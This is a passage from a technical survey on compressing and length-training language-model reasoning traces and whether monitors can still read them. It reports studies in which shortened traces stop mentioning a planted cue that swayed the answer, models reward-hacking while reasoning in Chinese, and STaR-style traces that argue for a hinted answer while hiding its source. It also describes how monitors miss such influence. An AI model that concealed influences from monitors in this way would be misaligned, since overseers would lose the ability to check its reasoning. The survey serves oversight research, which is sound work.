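where s is a step with |s| tokens and p_t(v) is the probability that a language model gives to token v at position t. H is close to 0 when the model is almost certain of each next token, as it often is when a trace restates the question or does simple arithmetic. Deleting low-entropy steps removes text the model could easily have predicted.

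Another score measures how much harder the final answer becomes to predict without the step:

D(s) = log P(y | x, r) − log P(y | x, r without s)

Here x is the question, r is the full trace and y is the answer. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to $32, the answer in the baker example, after the full trace, 0.88 without the check, and 0.30 without the final multiplication. The check then scores 0.02 and the final multiplication scores 1.10, so the program deletes the check first.

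Scoring by entropy usually keeps long garbled passages, because a language model can't easily predict what comes next in them and their entropy is therefore high. If 2% of a teacher's steps are garbled and the program deletes half of all steps but none of the garbled ones, the garbled share rises to 4%. Scoring by the effect on the answer would remove garbled steps that don't help produce the answer and keep those that do.

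However, a remark such as "this looks like a test" may have no effect on the answer to a mathematics problem, so the program would delete it based on that score, even though a monitor might need it for oversight.

Deleting steps with a small D also removes most checks that confirm a correct result, since the answer was already likely before the check and D is therefore small. Most of the checks left are ones that found an error. The student then sees few examples of routine checking and may stop checking on new problems. A developer would not see this harm in the training data, because every trace in it ends in a correct answer. Exempting checks from deletion can limit the harm, but it makes the traces longer.

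Xia and colleagues cite research suggesting that skipping whole steps can harm reasoning, because models benefit from longer traces. Deleting the sentence about spare rolls from the baker's trace would do little harm to test accuracy, but a person reading the pruned version wouldn't know why the spare rolls were ignored.

### Rewriting hundreds of thousands of traces

*Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) tested rewriting on a much larger scale. Two teachers, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, answered questions in mathematics, science, medicine and common sense. An answer filter left 283,335 traces from the Qwen teacher and 281,911 from gpt-oss.

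Two other models, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Mistral's Ministral-3-14B-Instruct, then rewrote every trace. Each received the question, the trace and the answer, and was asked for a shorter version that kept the essential steps and insights.

| Teacher | Rewriter | Average length after rewriting | Share of original length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Llama-3.3-70B | 1,008 characters | 14.2% |
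| Qwen3.5-397B | Ministral-3-14B | 613 characters | 8.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Llama-3.3-70B | 793 characters | 21.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Ministral-3-14B | 554 characters | 14.7% |

The researchers fine-tuned four students on the raw traces and on each set of rewrites. They trained all the weights of each student, and also trained three of the four with LoRA. Six more runs used only the answers, bringing the total to 48 runs. The rewrites cut training tokens to between 12% and 30% of the original number and made training 2.0 to 7.6 times faster. The students' typical traces were also roughly 3 to 19 times shorter.

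Raw traces gave the highest overall accuracy in all 14 combinations of teacher, student and training method. The table shows the four students that learned from the Qwen teacher with full fine-tuning. In seven additional runs, a program cut off each raw trace at the length of Ministral's rewrite, and the last column gives the results of the runs that used full fine-tuning.

| Student | Raw traces | Llama's rewrites | Ministral's rewrites | Raw traces cut off |
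|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53.2% | 48.1% | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5% | 66.5% | 65.2% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6% | 83.4% | 81.7% | 83.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5% | 76.9% | 75.4% | 76.9% |

A loss of about three points for a trace one-seventh as long may be worthwhile if running costs matter most. Among the three larger students in the table, the loss was greatest in medicine, at 4.7 to 8.5 points, and smallest in science, at 1.4 to 4.0. Griot and colleagues suggest that medical traces contain many separate facts, such as drug names and dosages, which a rewriter can't drop without losing useful information.

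Llama-3.1-8B was an exception in mathematics. With full fine-tuning, it scored 67.1% when trained on the Qwen teacher's raw traces and 70.2% when trained on Llama's rewrites of them. The version trained on raw traces often reached the 8,192-token limit before it answered. Shorter traces can improve accuracy for a student that tends to reach the token limit.

### What the rewriter removes and adds

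A rewriter seems well suited to removing visible quirks because it can drop a stray word, translate a Chinese phrase and repair the grammar in one pass, without a separate rule for each. But the student may then copy the rewriter's style.

The length of the students' traces supports this. The four students trained on Llama's rewrites of the Qwen traces wrote a median of 1,004 to 1,085 characters, and those trained on Ministral's rewrites wrote 685 to 745. Students of very different sizes thus wrote traces about as long as their rewriter's. Griot and colleagues measured length rather than phrasing, but in Anthropic's earlier paraphrasing experiment, a student picked up "This is wrong" from its paraphraser.

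To check whether the rewriting had corrupted the reasoning, the researchers had gpt-oss-120B compare 283,260 of the Qwen teacher's traces with each of their rewrites. It judged 98.1% of Llama's rewrites and 98.0% of Ministral's to be faithful, meaning only that they were consistent with the original trace.

The 2% error rate still amounts to more than 5,000 traces per rewriter. The most common faults were missing key steps, answers that didn't match and claims the original didn't support. The researchers told the judge to accept the removal of false starts and redundant exploration. A rewrite could therefore pass even if it left out every moment of doubt, though those moments might be very useful to a monitor.

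The judge also rated the clarity of the rewrites, but the published results include only the scores for consistency and support for the answer. The study shows that the training text mostly preserved the teacher's argument. It does not show whether people can follow what the students write, because the judge did not grade the students' own traces.

When comparing a sample of rewrites with the originals, a developer should therefore check whether the rewrites have dropped failed attempts or mentions of hints, or changed expressions of doubt. Keeping the originals also lets the developer train a student on them later for comparison. Rewriting the traces took much less time than generating them. On a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors, the Qwen teacher needed about 43.5 hours to write its traces, while Ministral rewrote them in 1 hour 9 minutes and Llama in 8 hours 19 minutes.

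### Cutting traces off partway

Training students on cut-off traces tests whether a rewrite helps beyond being short. Each example contained almost exactly as many tokens of reasoning as Ministral's rewrite, followed by the same final answer. Compared with Ministral's rewrites, the cut-off traces worked much worse for Llama-3.1-8B and slightly better for Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B.

However, training on cut-off traces lowered mathematics scores much more than overall scores. After full fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B scored 95.4% on mathematics with raw traces, 89.5% with Ministral's rewrites and 61.5% with cut-off traces. For gpt-oss-20B, the figures were 94.6%, 87.8% and 45.3%. The opening of a long derivation often stops well before the result, so the student learns to jump from an unfinished calculation to an answer. Most of the other test questions were multiple choice, where the opening of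 a trace may already contain the relevant facts.

This was not visible in the training loss. With the Qwen teacher, the loss was lower for cut-off traces than for Ministral's rewrites in every comparison, because the cut-off text was easier to predict. Cutting traces off also shortened students' reasoning less than rewriting did. Qwen3.5-9B wrote a median of 316 tokens of reasoning after full fine-tuning on cut-off traces and 148 after full fine-tuning on Ministral's rewrites, although the training traces were the same length.

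In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) found that partial traces can be worse than none. They studied web agents, models that carry out tasks on websites by clicking and typing. Google's Gemini 3 Pro attempted tasks on six sites, and another copy of the model judged whether it had succeeded. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on the 2,322 attempts judged successful, in which reasoning blocks averaged about 1,000 characters. The table shows Qwen's success on 381 new tasks.

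| Reasoning in the training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full traces | 41.5% |
| No traces | 33.6% |
| Each block cut to 500 characters | 31.0% |
| Each block cut to 250 characters | 26.8% |
| No training at all | 31.0% |

Training on blocks cut to 500 characters did not improve the student, and training on blocks cut to 250 made it worse. Lù and Reddy suggest that the student learned to produce thoughts that break off in the middle, which may be worse than acting without written reasoning.

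The difference between no traces and 500 characters is only about ten tasks, so it could be chance. The difference at 250 characters is about 26 tasks, which is more convincing. In Griot and colleagues' study, cut-off traces did worse than answers alone in only one of six comparisons (Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, 41.7% against 59.0%). Partial traces are therefore not always harmful, but a developer who must limit length should at least end each trace at a complete step.

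In the web-agent study, Gemini 3 Pro's visible traces did not get longer when it had a larger thinking budget, and a student trained on them completed just 24.4% of tasks. Lù and Reddy suspect, but have not tested, that the teacher did more reasoning internally and wrote only a summary. If they are right, developers who use commercial teachers may be training on traces that the teacher has already compressed.

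### Students that fail to stop

Training on shortened traces does not guarantee that the student will write short ones. After full fine-tuning on Llama's rewrites of the Qwen traces, Qwen3.5-0.8B hit the 8,192-token limit on 23.1% of test questions. Those responses raised the average length from 267 tokens to 2,097. The median trace was only 1,080 characters, so a developer who looked only at the median would have thought the compression had worked.

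Griot and colleagues attribute this to the student losing control of the token that ends a response. The same student almost never hit the limit with LoRA or with Ministral's rewrites, so shortening alone doesn't explain it. Removing the reasoning altogether led to worse failures. After full fine-tuning on answers alone, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-0.8B each reached the limit on 99.9% of questions.

A student like this is unpredictable for someone reviewing its traces. Most of its reasoning is brief, but about one response in four runs on for thousands of tokens. As with looping students, a comparison restricted to correct answers would miss most of these long responses.

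### Training a student to need less of the trace

Editing a trace changes the text that a student copies. In the truncation method of Silvestri and Cetin, described earlier, the student learns only to match the teacher's answer. The loss is

L = KL(p_teacher(y | x, r) ‖ p_student(y | x, r̄))

where r̄ is the beginning of the full trace r, and KL measures how far the student's probabilities for the answer tokens are from the teacher's. The student's own traces usually became shorter. For correct answers on GSM8K, Qwen3-4B's average fell from 783 tokens to 247, with accuracy at 93.6% compared with 94.5% before. On MATH-500, the average fell from 2,810 tokens to 1,570.

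In one example, the original model divides 20 lollipops among four friends, writes "Let me check that again", repeats the calculation and then writes "Did I miss anything?" The trained model does the division once and answers. Its shorter trace is easier to read and is written in full sentences, but like the pruned version of the baker's trace, it contains no check.

Length remained a useful warning sign of a wrong answer. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B's traces for wrong answers were 3.3 times as long as those for correct answers before training, and 2.7 times as long afterwards. Training did not shorten every model's traces. After training on Countdown number puzzles, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning wrote slightly longer traces for its correct answers on MATH-500, and its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 87.8%.

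The method's training loss rewards the student for reaching the same answer without the later part of the trace, so the answer should depend less on what the student writes there. This makes the trace less useful for oversight if a monitor's user relies on it as a record of necessary work, even when every sentence is clear. The intervention tests described earlier could measure how much this dependence falls.

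Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, go further towards a student that writes little or no reasoning. They use two copies of the same Qwen3 model. The teacher copy works in thinking mode, and its weights stay fixed. It sees the question and the first part of a trace it wrote earlier, a share α of the whole. The student copy, with thinking mode off, sees only the question. The student writes a response, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's by minimising

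L = Σ_t Σ_v q_t(v) log(q_t(v) / p_t(v))

where q_t(v) and p_t(v) are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to token v at position t. With α = 0.5, the teacher has already read half of the reasoning and tends to continue from there, so the student learns to start halfway through. With α = 1, the teacher has read all of it and moves on to the solution.

This loss may also keep out strange words better than ordinary fine-tuning does. Suppose that at some position the teacher would write a stray word 10% of the time, and the student 0.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text raises the student's score for the word by an average of 0.1 − 0.001 = 0.099. This loss raises it by q(log(p/q) + KL), where KL is the inner sum at that position, about 0.1 here. That comes to 0.0047, which is 21 times smaller. The student should therefore be slow to pick up words it rarely uses, although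 this is a prediction from the formula rather than an experimental result.

How much reasoning a student can skip depends on the task. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored 86% with thinking mode off and 94% with it on, using about 2,300 tokens in thinking mode. After training with α = 1, the student scored about 92% with roughly an eighth of those tokens. The second task was to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points share a colour. The student trained with α = 1 wrote about 70 tokens and solved only 12% of these problems, down from 29% before training. With α = 0.7, it solved 97.5%, compared with the teacher's 92%, and used about half as many tokens as the teacher.

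A student that Kalwar and colleagues fine-tuned directly on the teacher's solutions, with no traces, solved 88.7% of the graph-colouring problems in about 68 tokens, which complicates their conclusion that a student can't fully absorb the reasoning for this task. The same student solved only 11.4% of a set of harder graphs. On GSM8K it scored 0% and kept writing until it reached the token limit, as Griot and colleagues' answer-only students often did. A student can thus learn to answer familiar problems without visible reasoning, and a reader couldn't tell from its output that it would fail on a slightly harder problem.

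*Masked Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati) applies a related idea to different models, a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a 0.5-billion-parameter student. During training, the student receives 0, 100 or 1,000 tokens of the teacher's trace and learns to produce the solution.

Partly masked students still write some reasoning, but Kalwar and colleagues observe that their traces "seem disconnected", as if they began in the middle. For the baker's problem, such a student might open with "So that's 8 bags, and 8 × 4 = 32", which is legible but omits the division of 50 by 6. The teacher never wrote a trace that started there, so this quirk comes from the training method.

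The observation comes from reading examples, not from a legibility or coverage score. Xia and colleagues evaluated their models on accuracy, token count and speed, and Griot and colleagues compared students on accuracy and length. None of these measures would show that a trace is missing its beginning, so a developer who uses any of these methods should grade the student's traces for coverage as well as legibility.

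## Reinforcement learning for shorter traces and what a monitor can still see

Studies of edited traces don't settle whether a monitor can still detect when something has improperly influenced the student's answer. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this directly in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. In October 2026, they compared models before and after training that shortened their traces.

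In their study, a reward pushed the model toward shorter traces, whereas compression changes the text a student is trained on. With a length reward, the model writes its own attempts, and training reinforces short ones that reach the right answer. Steps the model needs are therefore likely to survive, and it has no compressed text to imitate. But a rewriter that dropped every mention of a hint could teach a student to leave out mentions that a rewarded model would have kept. The study shows how shortening can affect oversight, but its numbers may not apply to students trained on compressed traces.

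### Three ways to reward a short trace

The first method, *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), cuts every attempt off at L tokens and gives a reward of 1 if the remaining text contains a correct answer, and 0 otherwise. An attempt that finishes within the limit gets no extra reward for being shorter.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target length in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", and vary it from question to question. The reward is

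R = 1[correct] − α · |target − length|

where 1[correct] is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They set α to 0.0003, so missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction costs 0.3.

The third method, the group length penalty, compares attempts at the same question. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take it from the Kimi team, which builds models at the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For each attempt, let

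λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct attempt receives a reward of 1 + βλ, where β sets the strength of the length reward. A wrong attempt receives the lower of βλ and 0, so shortness never gives it a positive reward.

The table applies all three rewards to four invented attempts at one question.

| Attempt | ThinkPrune, limit 2,000 | L1, target 1,000 | Group length penalty, β = 1 |
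|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens, wrong | 0 | −0.18 | 0 |
| 800 tokens, correct | 1 | 0.94 | 1.3 |
| 1,200 tokens, correct | 1 | 0.94 | 1.1 |
| 2,400 tokens, correct | 0 | 0.58 | 0.5 |

ThinkPrune rewards the 800-token and 1,200-token attempts equally because both fit the limit, and L1 does so because both miss its target by 200 tokens. The group length penalty gives the shorter attempt a higher reward, even if every attempt is already short.

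These methods can greatly shorten a distilled student's traces. Hou and colleagues lowered the limit from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000 while training R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Its average response length on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 10,355 tokens to 3,574, and its average accuracy went from 56.8% to 57.4%. Phrases that signal hesitation or self-correction became much rarer relative to text length, and those that signal checking became slightly rarer. Aggarwal and Welleck similarly found that words for self-correction and checking were about half as frequent in their model's 512-token outputs as in its 4,096-token outputs.

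Hou and colleagues also checked readability by measuring perplexity, which is how hard a text is for another model to predict. The student's perplexity barely changed, from 1.91 to 1.90. This makes widespread gibberish unlikely, but a trace that skips a step or repeats itself can be just as predictable as a complete one.

Commercial developers use such rewards too. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a model from the Korean company Naver that was trained for about 300 steps with L1's exact length target and for another 100 steps with a variant that sets only a maximum.

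### Predicting decisions and detecting influence

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured faithfulness and monitorability separately. They took their faithfulness measure from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). It is based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

For example, a model reads a description of a patient and predicts whether she has diabetes. A second model, the predictor, sees this answer and the description of another patient who differs in one or two features. It guesses what the first model will answer for the new patient, once without the first model's trace and once with it. If a is the share of correct guesses, the normalized simulatability gain is

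NSG = (a_with − a_without) / (1 − a_without)

A score of 1 means the trace makes every prediction correct, 0 means it doesn't help, and a negative score means it misleads the predictor. For the untrained Qwen3-8B, predictors were right 68.3% of the time without the trace and 77.8% with it, so the trace provided about 30% of the possible improvement. Mayne and colleagues found gains between 11% and 37% across 18 models, so even explanations from leading models didn't correct most of the predictors' errors.

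The second patient came from real records because invented changes can produce medically impossible people. The seven tasks also covered income, employee turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about a self-driving car.

The monitorability test plants a cue in the question, such as a statement that most colleagues favour option A. A monitor reads only the trace and judges whether the cue influenced the answer. The score, called g-mean², multiplies the monitor's success at detecting influence by its success at avoiding false alarms, so a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

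Nobody can tell whether the cue caused a particular A answer, since the model might have chosen A anyway. The score therefore estimates the minimum share of A answers that the cue caused. If the model picks A 20% of the time without the cue and 50% with it, the cue caused at least 30 of every 50 A answers given with it, or 60%. A monitor that flags 45% of all A answers given with the cue gets 0.45/0.60 = 0.75 for catching influence. If it also doesn't flag 90% of the responses it shouldn't flag, its score is 0.75 × 0.90, or about 0.68.

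### Less predictable answers

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo3-7B-Think on about 2,200 contest mathematics problems. They tested each L1 model with budgets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, so the nine trained models gave 15 settings. NSG fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings.

The table shows five of the settings. Consistency is how often a model gives its most common answer when asked the same question ten times.

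| Model and reward | Trace shorter by | NSG before | NSG after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkPrune | 42% | 29.8% | 29.6% | 90.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, group length penalty | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, group length penalty | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% | 89.1% | 84.9% |
| Olmo3-7B, ThinkPrune | 29% | 38.4% | 38.5% | 91.9% | 91.5% |
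| Olmo3-7B, L1 with 1,000 tokens | About 70% | 38.4% | 21.3% | 91.9% | 84.4% |

Across all 15 settings, the change in NSG correlated much more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46). If a model answers yes to the same question only 60% of the time, even a perfect predictor will be wrong 40% of the time, whatever trace it reads. Lower consistency therefore reduces the best accuracy a predictor can reach. By the researchers' estimate, this reduction explained more than half of the loss in 8 of the 11 settings where NSG fell.

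The diabetes task shows that a trace can become a worse guide to a model's answers while remaining just as readable. The original Olmo model answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others, and its traces named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic glucose levels, about half for those with prediabetic levels and a quarter for those with normal levels. Its traces still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk, but NSG on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

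The correlation with consistency is partly built into the measure, because inconsistent answers lower the highest NSG that any trace can reach. The 15 settings also share just three starting models. Still, the finding suggests an easy extra test. After training a model to write shorter traces, developers can ask it each question ten times and see whether its answers vary more than before.

The traces themselves did get worse in the cases where a reader most needs them, when a small change to the input changes the model's answer. Even before training, reading the traces reduced predictors' accuracy in these cases by 2 to 3 points. After training, it reduced accuracy by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings. In one example, from a model before any length training, two patients differed only in genetic risk. In its trace for the first patient, the model dismissed genetic risk and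 settled on glucose, but it gave a different answer for the second. All three predictors given the trace got the second answer wrong, while all three without the trace got it right.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared each trained model with its starting model, not with a copy trained the same way but without a length reward. Some of the lost consistency might therefore come from training a general model only on contest mathematics. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* makes this more plausible, since it found that the effect of reinforcement learning on monitorability depends strongly on the training data, including its diversity.

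### When the trace hides an influence

Training for shorter traces had little effect on how well a monitor detected sycophancy, where a model adjusts its answer to what a user seems to want. The model had to help a user make a decision, and its context included either a summary of the user's views or material such as emails that revealed them. No trained model's g-mean² fell by more than 0.08, although some traces were up to 70% shorter. Even the shortest traces opened with a summary of the user and connected the answer to the user's views.

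The results were worse on 150 medical exam questions with a misleading cue about what colleagues believe or what doctors usually diagnose. Scores fell by 0.1 or less for most trained models, but L1 with a 512-token budget lowered them by more than 0.2 on all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B.

Medical questions may be harder to monitor because the model can always give a clinical reason for the answer the cue suggests. In the sycophancy test, the user's views are relevant to the request, so the model has an ordinary reason to mention them. This explanation is a guess, but it suggests that developers who train a model to produce shorter traces should test it with cues whose suggested answers it could easily justify on other grounds.

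The influence disappeared in two ways. On Qwen3-8B with the smallest budget, the traces often stopped mentioning the cue. Among responses that gave the cued answer, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue in 40%, up from 6% before training. One question described a teenager with a fever and rigid muscles after surgery. The cue said that doctors most often chose cyproheptadine, but the correct answer was dantrolene. Both versions of the model chose cyproheptadine. The original model named the cue as its reason, while the trained model gave only clinical reasons in its shortened trace.

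On Qwen3-4B, the cue often stayed in the trace but appeared to confirm a conclusion the model had reached for medical reasons. The share of these cases rose from 11% to 37%. One trace contained the line "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect", as though the colleagues were agreeing with the model. A search for mentions of the cue would find this line, but someone reading it would have no reason to think the cue had caused the answer.

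The monitor's instructions affect how much these cases count against the model. Under those instructions, the monitor treats a cue as harmless if the model mentions it only to check an answer it has already reached. A developer could have the monitor flag every mention instead, which would recover many of the Qwen3-4B cases but cause more false alarms. This change wouldn't help with Qwen3-8B, whose traces omitted the cue.

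Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that models tended to lose more monitorability the more training shortened their traces relative to the original length (a correlation of 0.68). Absolute length was a poor predictor of monitorability. For example, Olmo with L1's smallest budget wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B with ThinkPrune but was less monitorable (0.49 against 0.83).

Relative length is probably not the full explanation either. On a general knowledge benchmark, the group length penalty cut Olmo's traces from 3,162 tokens to 590, while L1's smallest budget cut them only to 783. Yet L1 caused the larger loss of monitorability on the medical questions, and it also did more damage to accuracy. On MATH-500, ThinkPrune shortened Qwen3-4B's traces from 5,497 tokens to 1,061 and raised accuracy from 89% to 93%, while L1's smallest budget shortened them to 436 and lowered accuracy to 69%. The worst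 result for oversight therefore comes from a model that developers would probably reject for its accuracy alone.

A monitor's score also doesn't measure how often a cue sways the model. Training made some models more susceptible to the medical cues, though it did not generally make them more sycophantic. The group length penalty raised Olmo's susceptibility to the cue about common diagnoses from 25 percentage points to 39. When a cue influences more answers, a monitor that catches the same share of them will miss a larger number.

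Other studies of length penalties have produced conflicting results. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite work by MacDermott and colleagues in which a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, although some models learned to exploit flaws in their reward while reasoning in Chinese. They also cite Kaufmann and colleagues, who predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this on toy tasks. None of these studies covers long tasks in which a model uses tools and might hide a second goal. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tried to include such tasks, but even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete them reliably enough.

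### Further training of students distilled from R1

Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not grade legibility. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, Julian H, RohanS and colleagues tried to produce a model that reasoned well in text that people couldn't follow. They started with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, both of which usually write readable traces. The project, posted in January 2026, was part of SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research.

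They first gave the larger student token budgets, using a reward based on L1. With a mix of 10-token and 500-token budgets, its responses to the 10-token questions shrank to about 270 tokens, still far above the target, and it answered 86.5% correctly. When given 500 tokens, it sometimes made up a second problem to fill the budget.

A stricter run set a budget of 50 tokens per problem for about 30,000 problems. By the end, the student mostly produced traces of exactly the right length that contained little calculation. In one problem, a runner finishes a 200-metre race in 18 seconds, 7 seconds ahead, and the student had to work out by how many metres he wins. Each sentence in its trace is readable, but the trace contains no reasoning. The student wrote that it knew the speeds and the time difference, then said twice that the result was 14 metres. The correct answer is 56.

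In another run, the researchers lowered the budget gradually and allowed some deviation from it. Responses shrank to about 180 tokens, and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The student tended to list its plan in the trace and do the calculations in the answer. A monitor that read only the trace would miss those calculations. After shortening a model's traces, a developer should therefore check whether its answers have become longer, and give the monitor both the traces and the answers.

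The researchers found no example of compressed reasoning that was both illegible and useful. They did produce nonsense another way, by training the 1.5-billion-parameter student at a sampling temperature of 1.5 with a small bonus for improbable tokens. The student gradually filled its text with fragments of code and words in many languages, but its accuracy on GSM8K stayed the same or improved. In one response, it correctly subtracted a $240 trade-in from the price of an $800 phone and divided the remaining $560 by $80 a week, with gibberish between the steps.

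A high temperature makes nonsense tokens much more likely. Suppose a sensible next token has a probability of 99.9%, and 10,000 nonsense tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally. At a temperature of 1.5, the nonsense tokens' combined probability rises to about 18%. A student can't avoid such tokens entirely during training, so it has to learn to reach the answer despite them.

Lowering the temperature to 1.3 or removing the bonus nearly eliminated the nonsense on GSM8K. But on a larger set of problems, a student trained at a temperature of 1.5 without the bonus eventually wrote some nonsense even when sampled at 1. The researchers don't know why. Some of the same tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in separate training runs, so a developer who finds an odd word in one run could search for it in others.

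The third experiment rewarded the student for diverging from its starting model, whereas developers normally penalize divergence. The student often solved the problem in plain English and then added hundreds of tokens of repeated punctuation. This is an easy way to diverge because text added after the solution can't spoil the finished reasoning. With a temperature of 0.3 during training, students' outputs often stayed readable throughout, despite the reward for divergence.

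Both students had learned from traces that DeepSeek had screened for readability, but they still acquired new quirks. In DeepSeek's own test, language mixing had similarly increased during reinforcement learning unless a reward discouraged it. A good legibility score after distillation therefore applies only until the next training stage, and a developer should repeat the measurement after each stage.

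### How reassuring the failed attempts are

Julian H and colleagues failed to produce illegible compressed reasoning, which they find somewhat reassuring because many leading models now train with token budgets. They suggest that budgets may be a relatively safe way to influence a trace. Their results do make it seem less likely that a budget quickly pushes a small model into shorthand that people can't read.

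But a student with 7 billion parameters may be unable to invent one. When its budget became too small, it guessed, whereas a larger model might compress its steps and keep its accuracy. Big-Math, the problem set for the budget experiments, also mixes grade-school arithmetic with harder problems, and the easy ones put little pressure on a model to develop one. The researchers acknowledge that larger models or better rewards might change the result.

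In a comment on *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a reader who posts as williawa described a contrary case. While he was training Qwen3-4B to forecast events on prediction markets, its traces shrank because the task was too hard for it to reason productively. He added a penalty for traces outside a window of 800 to 1,200 tokens, and the language became strange. The surviving example includes the sentence "Main concern is date SSPT 2 is to Sony Pro release timeline." A window of 200 to 1,000 tokens gave normal traces, while one centred on 1,600 tokens gave complete gibberish. Higher temperatures sped up the drift.

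This is weak evidence, because williawa has deleted the logs and nobody has repeated the experiment. The penalty also made traces longer than they would otherwise have been, so the result doesn't contradict the finding about tight budgets, but it does count against calling budgets safe in general. Exact targets such as L1's penalise short traces as well as long ones, and can create the same need for filler. Someone who only wants to save tokens can avoid this by setting a maximum instead.

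The nonsense in the distilled students' traces also may not stay useless. Another commenter expects that, with enough training, a model will start to use gibberish because it is there. The researchers read the traces and judged that the strange tokens did not contribute to the answer, since the legible parts were enough to reach it. They note that *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported a large drop in R1's accuracy after its illegible text was removed. But those R1 traces probably came from a faulty server, and cutting up a trace can itself lower accuracy.

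Following a suggestion from Fabien Roger, the researchers propose a better test, modelled on his paraphrasing experiment. A developer would train one copy of the base model on the student's full outputs and another on the same outputs with the gibberish deleted, then compare the two copies' accuracy. Nobody has yet run this test on these students.

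## Self-training on a model's own correct traces

In self-training, the current model answers a set of questions, the developer fine-tunes a model on the traces that pass the answer filter, and the loop repeats. In each round, the developer can fine-tune either the latest model or the original one. Each generation's model writes the traces for the next, so the source of the traces changes, unlike in distillation from a stored dataset.

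### STaR and ReST-EM

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this loop to teach GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to reason about everyday questions. They put ten worked examples in the prompt, had the model write a short trace for each of 9,741 questions, and trained the original model on the traces that led to correct answers. The trained model scored 68.8% on CommonsenseQA, a five-option multiple-choice test, compared with 60.0% for a GPT-J trained to answer directly.

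Adding a second source of traces raised the score to 72.5%. When the model got a question wrong, the researchers gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for a trace leading to that answer, and deleted the hint from the training example. This trains a model to write arguments for an answer it already had without disclosing the answer's source, as in the chemistry trace that omitted its leaked key. One trace contained an argument that a man was waiting for his wife at an airport, but ended with the hinted answer, "train station".

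In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran the loop on Google's much larger PaLM 2 models and called it ReST-EM. They sampled 32 solutions for each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and kept at most ten correct ones per problem, so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the data. The largest model scored 41% after two generations and 41.9% after three. A single generation with three times as many solutions reached only 40.3%, so extra data alone doesn't explain the gain from repeating the loop. On a smaller set of programming problems, however, a second generation made the model worse, and the researchers suspect overfitting.

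Neither study tracked legibility from one generation to the next, but STaR has some relevant evidence. Twenty people ranked traces that justified correct answers, and they were 30% more likely to rank the self-trained model's trace above the one GPT-J wrote before self-training. But some traces explained nothing even though their answers were correct, and a filter that checks only the answer would keep them. For example, when asked where else people can gain knowledge besides school or text, the model wrote that the answer must be a place where someone can gain knowledge, then chose "meeting".

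The style of the traces also drifted further and further from the worked examples after the researchers stopped including them in the prompt. Keeping the examples in the prompt greatly reduced the drift, which gives developers an easy way to keep a readable style.

### What the answer filter does to a quirk

Suppose a share p of a model's traces has some quirk. These traces are correct at rate a₁, and the others at rate a₀. Of all the traces, a share p·a₁ is correct with the quirk, and (1 − p)·a₀ is correct without it. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds of the quirk in the filtered data:

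p′/(1 − p′) = (a₁/a₀) · p/(1 − p)

This is a special case of a rule in Singh and colleagues' account of ReST-EM, in which a trace's frequency in the filtered data is proportional to the model's probability of producing it times its reward. If the next model imitates the filtered data perfectly, its share of quirky traces is p′. After n such generations, the odds of a quirky trace are (a₁/a₀)ⁿ times the original odds.

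For example, if traces with the quirk are correct 77% of the time and the others 70%, the odds of a trace having the quirk grow by a factor of 1.1 per generation. In the table, the quirk starts in 5% of traces.

| Factor per generation | After 1 | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| 1.0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1.1 | 5.5% | 6.5% | 7.8% | 12.0% |
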